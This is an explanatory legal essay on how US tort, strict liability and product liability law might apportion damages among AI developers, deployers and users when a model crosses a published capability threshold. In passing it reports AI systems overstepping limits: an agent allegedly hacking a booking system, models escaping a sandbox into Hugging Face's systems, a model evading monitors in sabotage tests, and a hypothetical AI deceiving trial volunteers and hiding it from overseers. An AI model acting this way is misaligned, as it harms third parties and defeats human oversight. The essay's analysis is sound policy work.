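# Apportioning liability between AI developers and deployers when a capability limit is crossed

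## Capability limits, the supply chain and the elements of a tort claim

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of data, that can hold a conversation, write software and increasingly plan and carry out long tasks as an agent. A few companies train the most capable models, and many other companies and some individuals build products on them. When one of those products helps somebody do serious damage, the people harmed can try to recover their losses from the company that trained the model, the company that adapted it, or the person who used it. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for damages, determines which of them has to pay and in what proportion.

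Tort law has this role partly by default. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the existing rules on developing and releasing such models "anemic" and argues that judge-made tort law will largely govern the field until legislatures do more. American courts have begun to hear the first of these suits, many of them about chatbots and suicide. Dangerous capabilities would raise a different sort of case, in which a model has helped a novice make a biological weapon or has broken into the computers of a power station or hospital.

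Governments and AI companies have tried to set limits on the dangerous abilities of AI models. A capability limit is a stated level of dangerous ability that a model must not have, or must not have without added safeguards. Most limits now in use are of the second kind.

### Prohibitions, thresholds and contract terms

Capability limits come from legislation, the policies that developers publish about their own models, and the contracts under which they sell access. These sources have very different legal force.

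A legal prohibition is the strongest kind of capability limit, but prohibitions aimed at an ability as such seem to be rare. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites one example, the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which as of early 2025 contained a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. That offence targets the model itself, whereas most legislation targets what people do with a model. The US Take It Down Act, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes as the main federal AI-specific law so far, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but does not forbid building a model that could produce them.

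Developers' published thresholds get much more attention, and it is easy to mistake them for bans. OpenAI grades its models under a policy that it calls the Preparedness Framework, whose top grade is "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out what that grade means for cybersecurity. A model qualifies in either of two ways:

- It can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many well-protected critical systems, without human intervention.
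- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met this threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

This did not breach the framework, because the Critical grade required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards during development and before release. The company delayed parts of the work while it tested protections, trained the model to refuse more requests, added monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then concluded that the remaining risk was low enough to go ahead. The same happened in November with two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According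 to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both reached Critical for cybersecurity and the lower grade of High for biology and chemistry, and OpenAI released both with tighter default restrictions. OpenAI conceded that the restrictions hinder some legitimate security research.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar scheme for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with biological safeguards.

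The developer writes the threshold, runs or commissions most of the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, accepts Anthropic's judgement that its November model, Mythos 5.2, also falls short of CB-2, but he complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed the answer. He quotes one exercise whose results could be read either way. Of 16 participants working on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

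A developer can also change how it defines a capability limit. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry from a service that tracks company policies, notes that Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold. The earlier wording focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the newer wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet.

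Contract terms are the remaining source of limits, and they restrict how a model is used, not what it can do. A developer can sell access to a model that is able to attack networks, on condition that the customer does not use it to do so without the network owner's permission. If the customer breaks that condition, the developer can cut off access or sue for breach of contract. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. A patient whose hospital is taken offline by an attack has no contract with the developer, so the patient usually cannot sue on the developer's terms of use, even if the attack clearly violated them, and needs a claim in tort instead.

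### From developer to user

An upstream developer trains a general-purpose model and releases it or sells access to it. A downstream deployer builds on someone else's model and offers the result to users, or uses it itself. A user gives the finished system its task. Often a cloud provider runs the model on its machines, and Axios lists cloud providers among those who might share responsibility.

Deployers differ in how much they change a model. Some only add a new interface. Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, or connect it to tools and software that let it do more. Williams and colleagues reserve the term "downstream developer" for those who modify the model. They note that these developers may know too little about the underlying model to see what risks they are adding, while the company that trained it cannot predict every change that others will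 make. Each has part of the information needed to prevent an accident, and a court that later has to decide who was careless will face the same division of knowledge.

How a developer provides access to a model determines who can act on a problem once the model is in use. If customers send requests through an interface, the model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the numerical parameters, and anyone can download, run and change them.

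| Form of access | Example | Who can monitor use | Who can change the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, open to all customers | Claude Fable 5.2 | Developer, and the deployer within its own product | Developer, and the deployer if the developer offers fine-tuning | Developer |
| Interface, approved customers only | Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber | As above, with more known about each customer | As above | Developer, one customer at a time if need be |
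| Open weights | The model whose weights Baidu published | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, once copies have spread |

The difference between the first two rows can be small. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that these are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when a request to Fable looks like exploit writing, or like most kinds of biology research, the system blocks it and passes the question to an older Claude model. The dangerous ability is therefore present in both products, and customers are buying different filters around it.

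Open weights are not a marginal case, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports Baidu's open-weight release in the same week's news as OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-6 Cyber. Still, the top models are mostly closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, none of which customers can download.

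A developer that still runs its model after release can correct how it responds to dangerous requests, but it cannot correct copies on other people's machines. OpenAI made this kind of correction to GPT-6.2 Astra before release. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, had early access to the model in October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the outer layer of biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests from a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

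OpenAI monitors all use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and the system can stop a task that looks unauthorised. But the company's own tests found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Monitoring therefore gives a developer only partial control, because it can miss some of what a model does, and this will matter when a court asks what the developer could reasonably have prevented.

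### Four ways across the line

The simplest case is a model that already has the ability when the developer sells it. GPT-6 Astra is one by OpenAI's own account, and outside testing points the same way. Mathur reports on a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models had to break through a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had started the models further inside the network than the institute intended, so the result is weak evidence of how well they could break in from outside. A real attacker would also have to get past the developer's safeguards and any defenders monitoring the network. Even so, nobody downstream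 had to add anything to the model to produce this ability.

Harm of this kind does not always require a malicious user. Axios mentions an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger from deliberate misuse, and its safeguards for Astra are meant to cover both.

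In other cases the deployer creates or uncovers the ability by fine-tuning. According to Williams and colleagues, fine-tuning can make the model more capable or weaken the developer's safety training. Either can happen by accident. A company might improve a model's performance on a legitimate task that shares skills with a dangerous one. Security work is an obvious example, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it. OpenAI sells a model for this work, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while keeping within the scope that researchers set. Because OpenAI did both the original training and the specialisation, responsibility is easier to trace than when a deployer specialises the model.

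Users can also cross a capability limit. Some defeat the safeguards, usually with a "jailbreak", a request phrased or staged so that the model complies when it should refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, although other filters sit behind it. Other users need no jailbreak, because the developer openly offers the ability they want. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every level of access because defenders need that ability, but intruders can use it too.

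Finally, a model can cross a limit during a capability test, before the developer has released it to anyone. A capability test evaluates whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and a realistic one gives the model a reason and the means to try. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models for this reason in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research. The containment can fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Such a case has no deployer or user to share the blame.

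### What an injured person has to prove

Crossing a capability limit is not itself a tort. The usual claim is for negligence, which requires the injured person to prove four things.

**Duty.** The defendant owed the injured person, or people in that position, an obligation to take reasonable care.

**Breach.** The defendant fell short of that standard, for instance by releasing a model without tests that a careful company would have run.

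To prove **causation**, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach (but-for causation) and that the link between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The second requirement is harder to meet when a user commits a crime, because a court may treat the crime as a superseding cause, a later act that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability.

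**Injury.** The claimant must have suffered harm of a kind that courts compensate. Bodily injury and property damage clearly qualify. Purely financial or emotional losses are harder to recover, and Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to cover them when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

Negligence is a form of fault liability, so a defendant who took reasonable care is not liable. Under strict liability, the claimant must still show that the defendant's activity caused the injury, but the defendant's care is no defence. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how risky it remains when people do it carefully and how common it is. A claimant may also be able to use product liability, which makes those who make or sell a defective product pay for the injuries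 it causes. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, and for some types of defect the argument can closely resemble one about negligence.

The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most when a developer has been careful and something terrible happens anyway. The developer pays under strict liability, but under negligence the victims bear the loss unless someone else in the chain was at fault and has money. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that he does not expect courts to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least where judges regard the technology as useful to society. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is also the better rule, since it gives more weight to the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. But negligence is hard to prove, because a claimant has to show what reasonable care would have looked like in an industry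 whose norms are still forming, for a system whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Another law professor, Anat Lior, is less worried about the inspection problem. If a driverless car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court can infer fault from that alone. It is less clear whether a court could infer fault when a model did exactly what a criminal told it to do.

All of these rules act after harm, because nobody can collect until somebody has been hurt. Other rules act before harm by requiring tests, reports or safeguards and penalising a company that skips them, whether or not anyone was injured. The fines under the EU's AI Act work this way. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes recent California proposals for independent monitors and emergency shutdowns, which would also act before harm. The two kinds of rule overlap in their effects, since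 a company that expects to be sued has a reason to be careful in advance. But damages deter only companies that can pay them, and they compensate only victims who can identify a defendant and prove the claim.

### The hospital case

Suppose a developer, D, trains a general-purpose model and licenses it to a deployer, P. P fine-tunes the model to find weaknesses in a client's network and confirm they are real, and sells the result as a security service. One of P's customers, U, uses the service to attack a hospital. The hospital's systems fail, which injures patients. Their damages come to $50 million.

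## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous capabilities

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the patients would not have to prove that anybody was careless, however thoroughly D had tested its model. Legal scholars disagree about whether the rule could cover a company that develops or releases an AI model with dangerous abilities.

### The two tests

American courts mostly take their definition of an abnormally dangerous activity from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of judge-made law that the American Law Institute publishes. The Restatements do not bind courts, but judges rely on them heavily. According to Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, most courts use the Restatement (Second), from 1977. Under its section 520, a court considers six factors:

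- whether the activity carries a high degree of risk of some harm to other people, their land or their possessions
- how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great
- whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk
- how far the activity falls outside common usage
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

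An activity does not need to meet all six factors, but one alone is not enough. Courts usually start by asking whether reasonable care would make the activity safe, because if it would, they see no reason to depart from negligence. They consider the danger that remains after the defendant has taken every reasonable precaution, even if some further precaution could prevent it.

Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when all actors use reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Common usage therefore always disqualifies an activity under section 20, whereas a judge applying section 520 can find that other factors outweigh it. Section 20 also omits the activity's value to the community, so a judge applying it has no obvious way to weigh the benefits of AI.

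Both tests concern harm to people and property. The patients' injuries would count, but the hospital's lost income on its own probably would not.

### The argument for including AI

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued at length that the rule should cover advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper since retitled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, combined strict liability with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He began from the claim, which he also made in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that training and deploying these systems is itself a risky activity. Put in terms of section 20, his argument runs as follows:

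1. Training and deploying the most capable models creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of harm to outsiders.
2. The risk remains when the developer takes reasonable care, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.
3. Training and deploying these models are not common activities, because they require enormous computing resources.
4. Whoever carries on an activity like this should pay for the harm it causes, and here that is the developer.

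In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares the developer to someone who uses explosives near other people or keeps a pet tiger, both of whom are already strictly liable. He thinks the most capable models clearly satisfy the common-usage condition with current technology, so he sees the size of the risk as the main question. He concedes that extending the doctrine this far would be a substantial innovation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) take a similar view of the law in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but warn that courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

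Henson reaches strict liability by applying section 520 to a much more ordinary product, an AI tool that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The tool predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because Black patients had historically spent less on healthcare, the tool passed over many who were sicker than the White patients it chose. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Henson concludes that the tool arguably meets three of the six factors: a high degree of risk, a likelihood of great harm, and a risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate.

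### Does the risk survive reasonable care?

Henson's evidence on reasonable care is weak. The manufacturer and the researchers changed what the tool predicted, which cut the measured bias by 84%. She emphasises the remaining 16%, which she roughly estimates could affect almost four million people. But if one design change removed most of the problem, a court could apply negligence and ask whether a careful manufacturer would have made that change earlier.

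She also proposes changing the test for AI by dropping common usage and location and adding a new factor, the inability to foresee the harm even with reasonable care. A court could then find an activity abnormally dangerous on that factor alone. Section 20 requires nearly the opposite, a foreseeable risk. The new factor also undermines her own example. She accepts that a court might find the bias foreseeable, because cost is an obviously flawed measure of need, and says negligence would then be the better fit.

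Developers of models with dangerous capabilities have often foreseen the harm and described it in a published threshold. Weil argues that developers can foresee a danger without knowing how to prevent it. The jailbreaks that still got past one layer of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards lend this some support.

However, section 20 concerns the risk that remains when *all* actors use reasonable care. A user who jailbreaks a model to attack a hospital is not using reasonable care, so the condition, read literally, excludes the risk of deliberate misuse, however large. It does include the risk that an agent will break into somebody's systems while pursuing a harmless goal for a careful user. Weil's argument is therefore better suited to models that cause harm on their own than to models that criminals use.

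### Makers and handlers

Ramakrishnan raises a related objection to the last step of Weil's argument. Even where an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. He cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms*, a 1985 Oregon case against a handgun maker, in which the court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity rather than result from improper use. The comments to section 20 treat gun sales the same way. A North Carolina court reached a similar result in 2013 for people who merely possess a dangerous object that someone else takes and uses to commit a crime.

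The best-known case on makers and handlers is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). American Cyanamid, a chemical company, had loaded a railway tank car with acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid. The car leaked in a rail yard near Chicago, and the railroad that ran the yard had to spend nearly $1 million on the clean-up. The railroad sued Cyanamid and won on strict liability in the trial court, but a federal appeals court reversed.

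Judge Richard Posner, who wrote the appeal opinion, reasoned that somebody's carelessness had caused the leak, because acrylonitrile does not escape from a sound, properly maintained tank car. Negligence law could therefore deal with the accident. In a passage Henson quotes, he wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The railroad therefore had to identify an activity that stayed dangerous even when people did it carefully, and could not rely on the chemical being hazardous.

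By the same reasoning, a model's dangerous capability is not enough to establish strict liability. The plaintiff has to specify whether the dangerous activity is training the model, releasing it, running it or using it in an attack. Weil meets this requirement by naming training and deploying as the activity. But Cyanamid made the chemical, leased the railcar, filled it and shipped it, and still escaped strict liability because careful handling would have prevented the leak. If careful handling by a deployer would have prevented an AI attack, the case is a poor precedent for holding the developer strictly liable.

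The precedent looks better for plaintiffs when careful handling would not have helped. Posner also wrote that the greater the risk and cost of an accident, the stronger the case for strict liability, because such liability makes the defendant consider changing the activity as well as taking more care. A chemical company might move a plant or ship less. An AI developer could delay a release or decide not to train a model for cyberattacks. If the known precautions leave a large risk, a court would most want to influence these decisions.

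Another difference is that a gun or a chemical leaves its maker's control, while a hosted AI model often does not. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the usual rule as protecting manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control and possession. A developer that publishes a model's weights fits that description fairly well, but one that runs the model on its own computers for customers is more like a blasting contractor taking orders. The developer that kept the power to monitor and withdraw its model would then be more exposed to strict liability than the one that gave it up. A court might hesitate to create an incentive to give up that power.

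### Common usage

Weil's premise that training and deploying these models is uncommon seems right if judged by the number of companies doing it. Ramakrishnan expects this to change as more developers, including Chinese ones, build models with highly dangerous abilities. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match Anthropic's newest hacking capabilities within a year and a half.

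Even if more developers trained dangerous models, the activity would not necessarily become common. Many construction companies use explosives, but courts still treat blasting as uncommon because only a small share of the population does it. By that measure, dozens of companies could train dangerous models without making the activity common enough to rule out strict liability.

The comments to section 20 raise a more serious difficulty for Weil. They treat sending electricity through power lines as common usage, even where a single company does all of it, because the wires run through the whole community and most people are connected to them. A developer could say the same about a general-purpose model with customers everywhere. The plaintiff would have to answer that the relevant activity is narrower, such as offering a model that can attack well-protected networks, and that most people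 have no connection with that. So a court has to decide how broadly to describe the activity before deciding whether it is common.

Henson would avoid the problem by removing common usage from the test. The usual justification for exempting common activities from strict liability is that people have accepted familiar risks. She doubts they have accepted the risks of AI, because they often do not know when they are dealing with it. In a Pew survey, only 30% of Americans correctly identified all six examples of AI in everyday life. She also points out that the Restatement (Second) makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground although flying is common. This is a reasonable case for changing the law, but a court that follows section 20 as written must apply both of its conditions.

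### Where to draw the line between capabilities

Strict liability for all advanced AI would cover far more than catastrophic capabilities. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet. He doubts that courts would hold the developer liable just because its model taught coding well. The obvious response is to limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help, and apply negligence to the rest.

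Ramakrishnan replies that nobody can draw this line clearly. He compares three abilities: carrying out a long, largely autonomous attack on critical infrastructure, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws in simple code. The first seems much more dangerous than the last, but the abilities differ by degree, with no clear break between them. A court would have to separate them by asking how much harm each is likely to cause and how strong the reasons are for releasing a model that has it. In his view, courts already ask these questions under negligence law, and do so more openly.

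He is probably right that the line depends on a judgement about risk, but it can still be useful. Speed limits also divide a continuous scale, and drivers benefit from knowing the limit before they set out. A court deciding one case after an accident is badly placed to give that kind of notice. How much legitimate work a line would affect also varies by field. Defenders in cybersecurity need many of the abilities that attackers use, whereas few legitimate users need a model that can replace the experts behind a new biological weapon.

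### Paying all the costs and keeping some of the benefits

Ramakrishnan would oppose strict liability even if the doctrinal problems were solved, because a developer would have to pay for all the harm its model causes while receiving only part of the benefit. The rest goes to other people who don't pay for it, which economists call an external benefit.

In a hypothetical case, D is deciding whether to sell a tool that finds security flaws. It expects a profit of $30 million before any damages. People who never pay D, such as patients whose records stay safe, would gain another $40 million. Even with reasonable care, D expects the tool to cause $50 million of harm, so the sale would leave society $20 million better off. Under strict liability, D would have to pay for that harm and would expect to lose $20 million, so it would keep the tool off the market. Under negligence, D would sell the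 tool because it would owe no damages if it took reasonable care.

If the outside benefit falls to $10 million, the total benefit is $40 million against $50 million of harm, so D should not sell. Strict liability still stops the sale. Negligence stops it only if a court finds that the sale itself was careless, however good D's precautions were. Courts can do this in principle, since the comments to section 520 accept that it may be negligent to carry on an activity at all if its value does not justify the risk. In practice, it is much easier for a court to decide whether D skipped a test than whether the product should have existed.

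The economist Steven Shavell, whom Ramakrishnan quotes, makes this the main argument for strict liability. He thinks strict liability is the better way to control how much of a risky activity people undertake, and that governments should reward external benefits with subsidies. In the first example, a $40 million subsidy would make the sale profitable again. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives much the same answer. He notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and he considers letting developers avoid paying for harm a poorly targeted form of support.

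Ramakrishnan's reply concerns how a model answers individual requests. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for honest work but could help an attacker. A general research grant doesn't remove D's reason to make the model refuse, because D gets the money either way and still takes on extra legal risk if the model answers. To fix this, a subsidy would have to reward particular abilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that a legislature will enact one or that officials could run it well. He makes the same point about questions on safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, where a developer that must pay for every misuse will train its model to say too little.

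This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against a rule limited to a few extreme abilities, because the developer has less useful behaviour to suppress. Even under such a rule, Ramakrishnan thinks a good reason for releasing a dangerous model, such as helping defenders repair their systems, removes most of the case for holding its developer liable without fault.

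Weil has a further argument that does not depend on subsidies. Under negligence, a developer can protect itself by adopting existing safety practices, but under strict liability it also gains from inventing better ones, since it pays for any harm that existing practices fail to prevent. This matters a good deal if existing practices are inadequate. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, defends strict liability without relying on incentives. It argues that even a reasonable company can wrong people when it hands over to a machine a task that calls for human care, and that the people harmed deserve payment even if the activity benefits everybody else. But this argument would apply to a very wide range of AI products, so it gives little reason to single out dangerous capabilities.

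### Catastrophes too large to pay for

Strict liability has little effect on a company's decisions about a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over, because the company cannot pay more than it has. Weil would deal with this by adding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It struggles to find volunteers, so it tricks and pressures people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug causes 100 of them $100,000 in harm each, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. He would divide that $2 billion among the 100 plaintiffs, so each would receive $20 million in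 punitive damages as well as compensation.

The $2 billion award matches the risk only if the developer was almost certain to face a case like this. If the chance of a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit had been only one in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect on the developer's decision. Weil accepts a version of this problem and says that his approach works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe.

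Companies might also learn to prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The hospital attack might pass this test, since filters that stop an attack on a hospital should also help to stop one on a power grid. If a jury put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the formula would add $100 million in punitive damages to the patients' $50 million.

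Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove against an AI developer. The size of the awards is also a problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process, and the award in Weil's clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation. A jury would also need a credible way to estimate a number like 0.2%. Weil calls this a formidable challenge, but argues that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong.

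### D, P or U?

In the hospital case, U carried out the most obviously dangerous activity, but the patients can sue U without the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities because U attacked the hospital on purpose. They need the doctrine to sue D or P, who are more likely to have $50 million.

P most closely resembles the handler of a dangerous substance. It fine-tuned the model for breaking into networks, which is an uncommon business, and its service carried out the attack on U's instructions. But P could have checked that U had authority over the hospital's network before letting the service access it. If that check would have worked, reasonable care could have removed the risk, and *Indiana Harbor Belt* points towards negligence rather than strict liability.

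The claim against D is weaker if D gave P a copy of the model. D then resembles the gun maker in *Burkett*, and P's fine-tuning puts D a step further from the harm. Ramakrishnan discusses a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer strictly liable for a resulting misdiagnosis, unless the developer had reason to expect the carelessness. If D ran the fine-tuned model on its own computers, the patients suing D could at least argue that D never gave up control of the dangerous thing. D would still answer that the danger came from U's crime.

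So under current law, strict liability of this kind would probably fail against both companies. The patients would have a much better argument against whoever was running the agent if U had asked the service to test U's own network, P had made every sensible check, and the agent had spread to the hospital anyway, because the harm would then have occurred without misuse and despite reasonable care. They would still have to show that the activity was not one of common usage.

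If D had announced before the attack that its model met a published threshold for attacks on well-protected systems, the announcement would help the patients show that the risk was foreseeable and serious. It would also weaken the complaint that nobody can separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones, because D would have done so itself.

It would not turn D from a supplier into an attacker, though, make the activity less common, or prove that reasonable care was useless. If D had judged before release that its safeguards were sufficient, as OpenAI did with Astra, D would cite that judgement in its defence. The patients would have a stronger case if D had defined its threshold as the point beyond which no known safeguard was adequate. Developers also choose and revise their own definitions, as Anthropic did when it reworded its CB-2 threshold. If courts tied strict liability to those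 definitions, developers would have a reason to write them narrowly.

### What a legislature could declare

A legislature could list the capabilities that carry strict liability instead of fitting AI into section 20. It could also drop the requirement that they not be in common usage, and hold developers liable even after a model has left their control. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require large developers to disclose their precautions against misuse of certain catastrophic capabilities, so lawmakers could start from some existing definitions. The list would still be partly arbitrary, but developers would know what was on it before releasing a model.

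Advance notice is central to Weil's proposal because developers change their behaviour when they expect to pay damages. They may not expect that until an appeal court has decided a case, which can take years. Weil says he is not arguing for judges to make these rules. He wants legislatures to require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, so that developers face a cost before anyone is hurt. He also suggests paying part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would need legislation too. A statute could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, but it could not override the constitutional limits on their size.

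Nuclear power offers a precedent for a special liability law. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared second layer of cover. In the most serious accidents they give up their usual defences, so victims need only prove that the accident caused their losses. In return, the Act caps what the industry has to pay. Henson wants a similar scheme for AI, because it would compensate victims quickly without exposing companies to unlimited claims.

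Weil objects to the cap because engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely and regulators can make them do it, but nobody can yet write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe. He wants developers and their insurers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that, under nuclear liability, operators also remain responsible for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would cover the deliberate misuse that section 20 seems to leave out. But it would not be fully strict, because the hospital's patients would still have to show that D's or P's safeguards were inadequate.

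## Defects, components and modification in United States product liability

The hospital's patients could bring a product liability claim, which does not depend on how dangerous D's business is as a whole. They would have to show that D supplied a defective product and that the defect injured them. State law governs most of these claims, and state courts again rely on the Restatements, mainly section 402A of the Restatement (Second), from 1965, and the volume of the Restatement (Third) on product liability, from 1998.

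A court must decide whether the thing that caused the harm is a product, whether the defendant distributed it commercially, and whether it was defective at the time. If somebody changed it afterwards, the court must also decide whether the change relieves the defendant of liability.

The patients never bought anything from D, but that does not bar their claim. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recounts how nineteenth-century courts mostly confined such claims to people who had a contract with the seller. *MacPherson v. Buick*, in the early twentieth century, let people sue a careless manufacturer they had never dealt with, and by the 1960s a manufacturer could be liable for a defect even if it had been careful. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976. Patients in a hospital that depends on its computers would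 have a good argument that they are foreseeable bystanders of a hacking tool.

### Is an AI model a product?

Section 402A gives only physical examples of products, such as a car and a water heater. The 1998 volume defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. It also includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Software could qualify on that basis.

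Ideas and information usually don't count as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that faulty software might also count as a product.

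The most important decision on an AI system so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. The defendants moved to dismiss the case, so the judge had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true.

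Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and therefore outside product liability. Garcia's complaint concerned both the app's content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and its design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent material, and had characters that imitated human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court held that the app "is a product for the purposes of Plaintiff's product liability claims" to the extent that those claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects.

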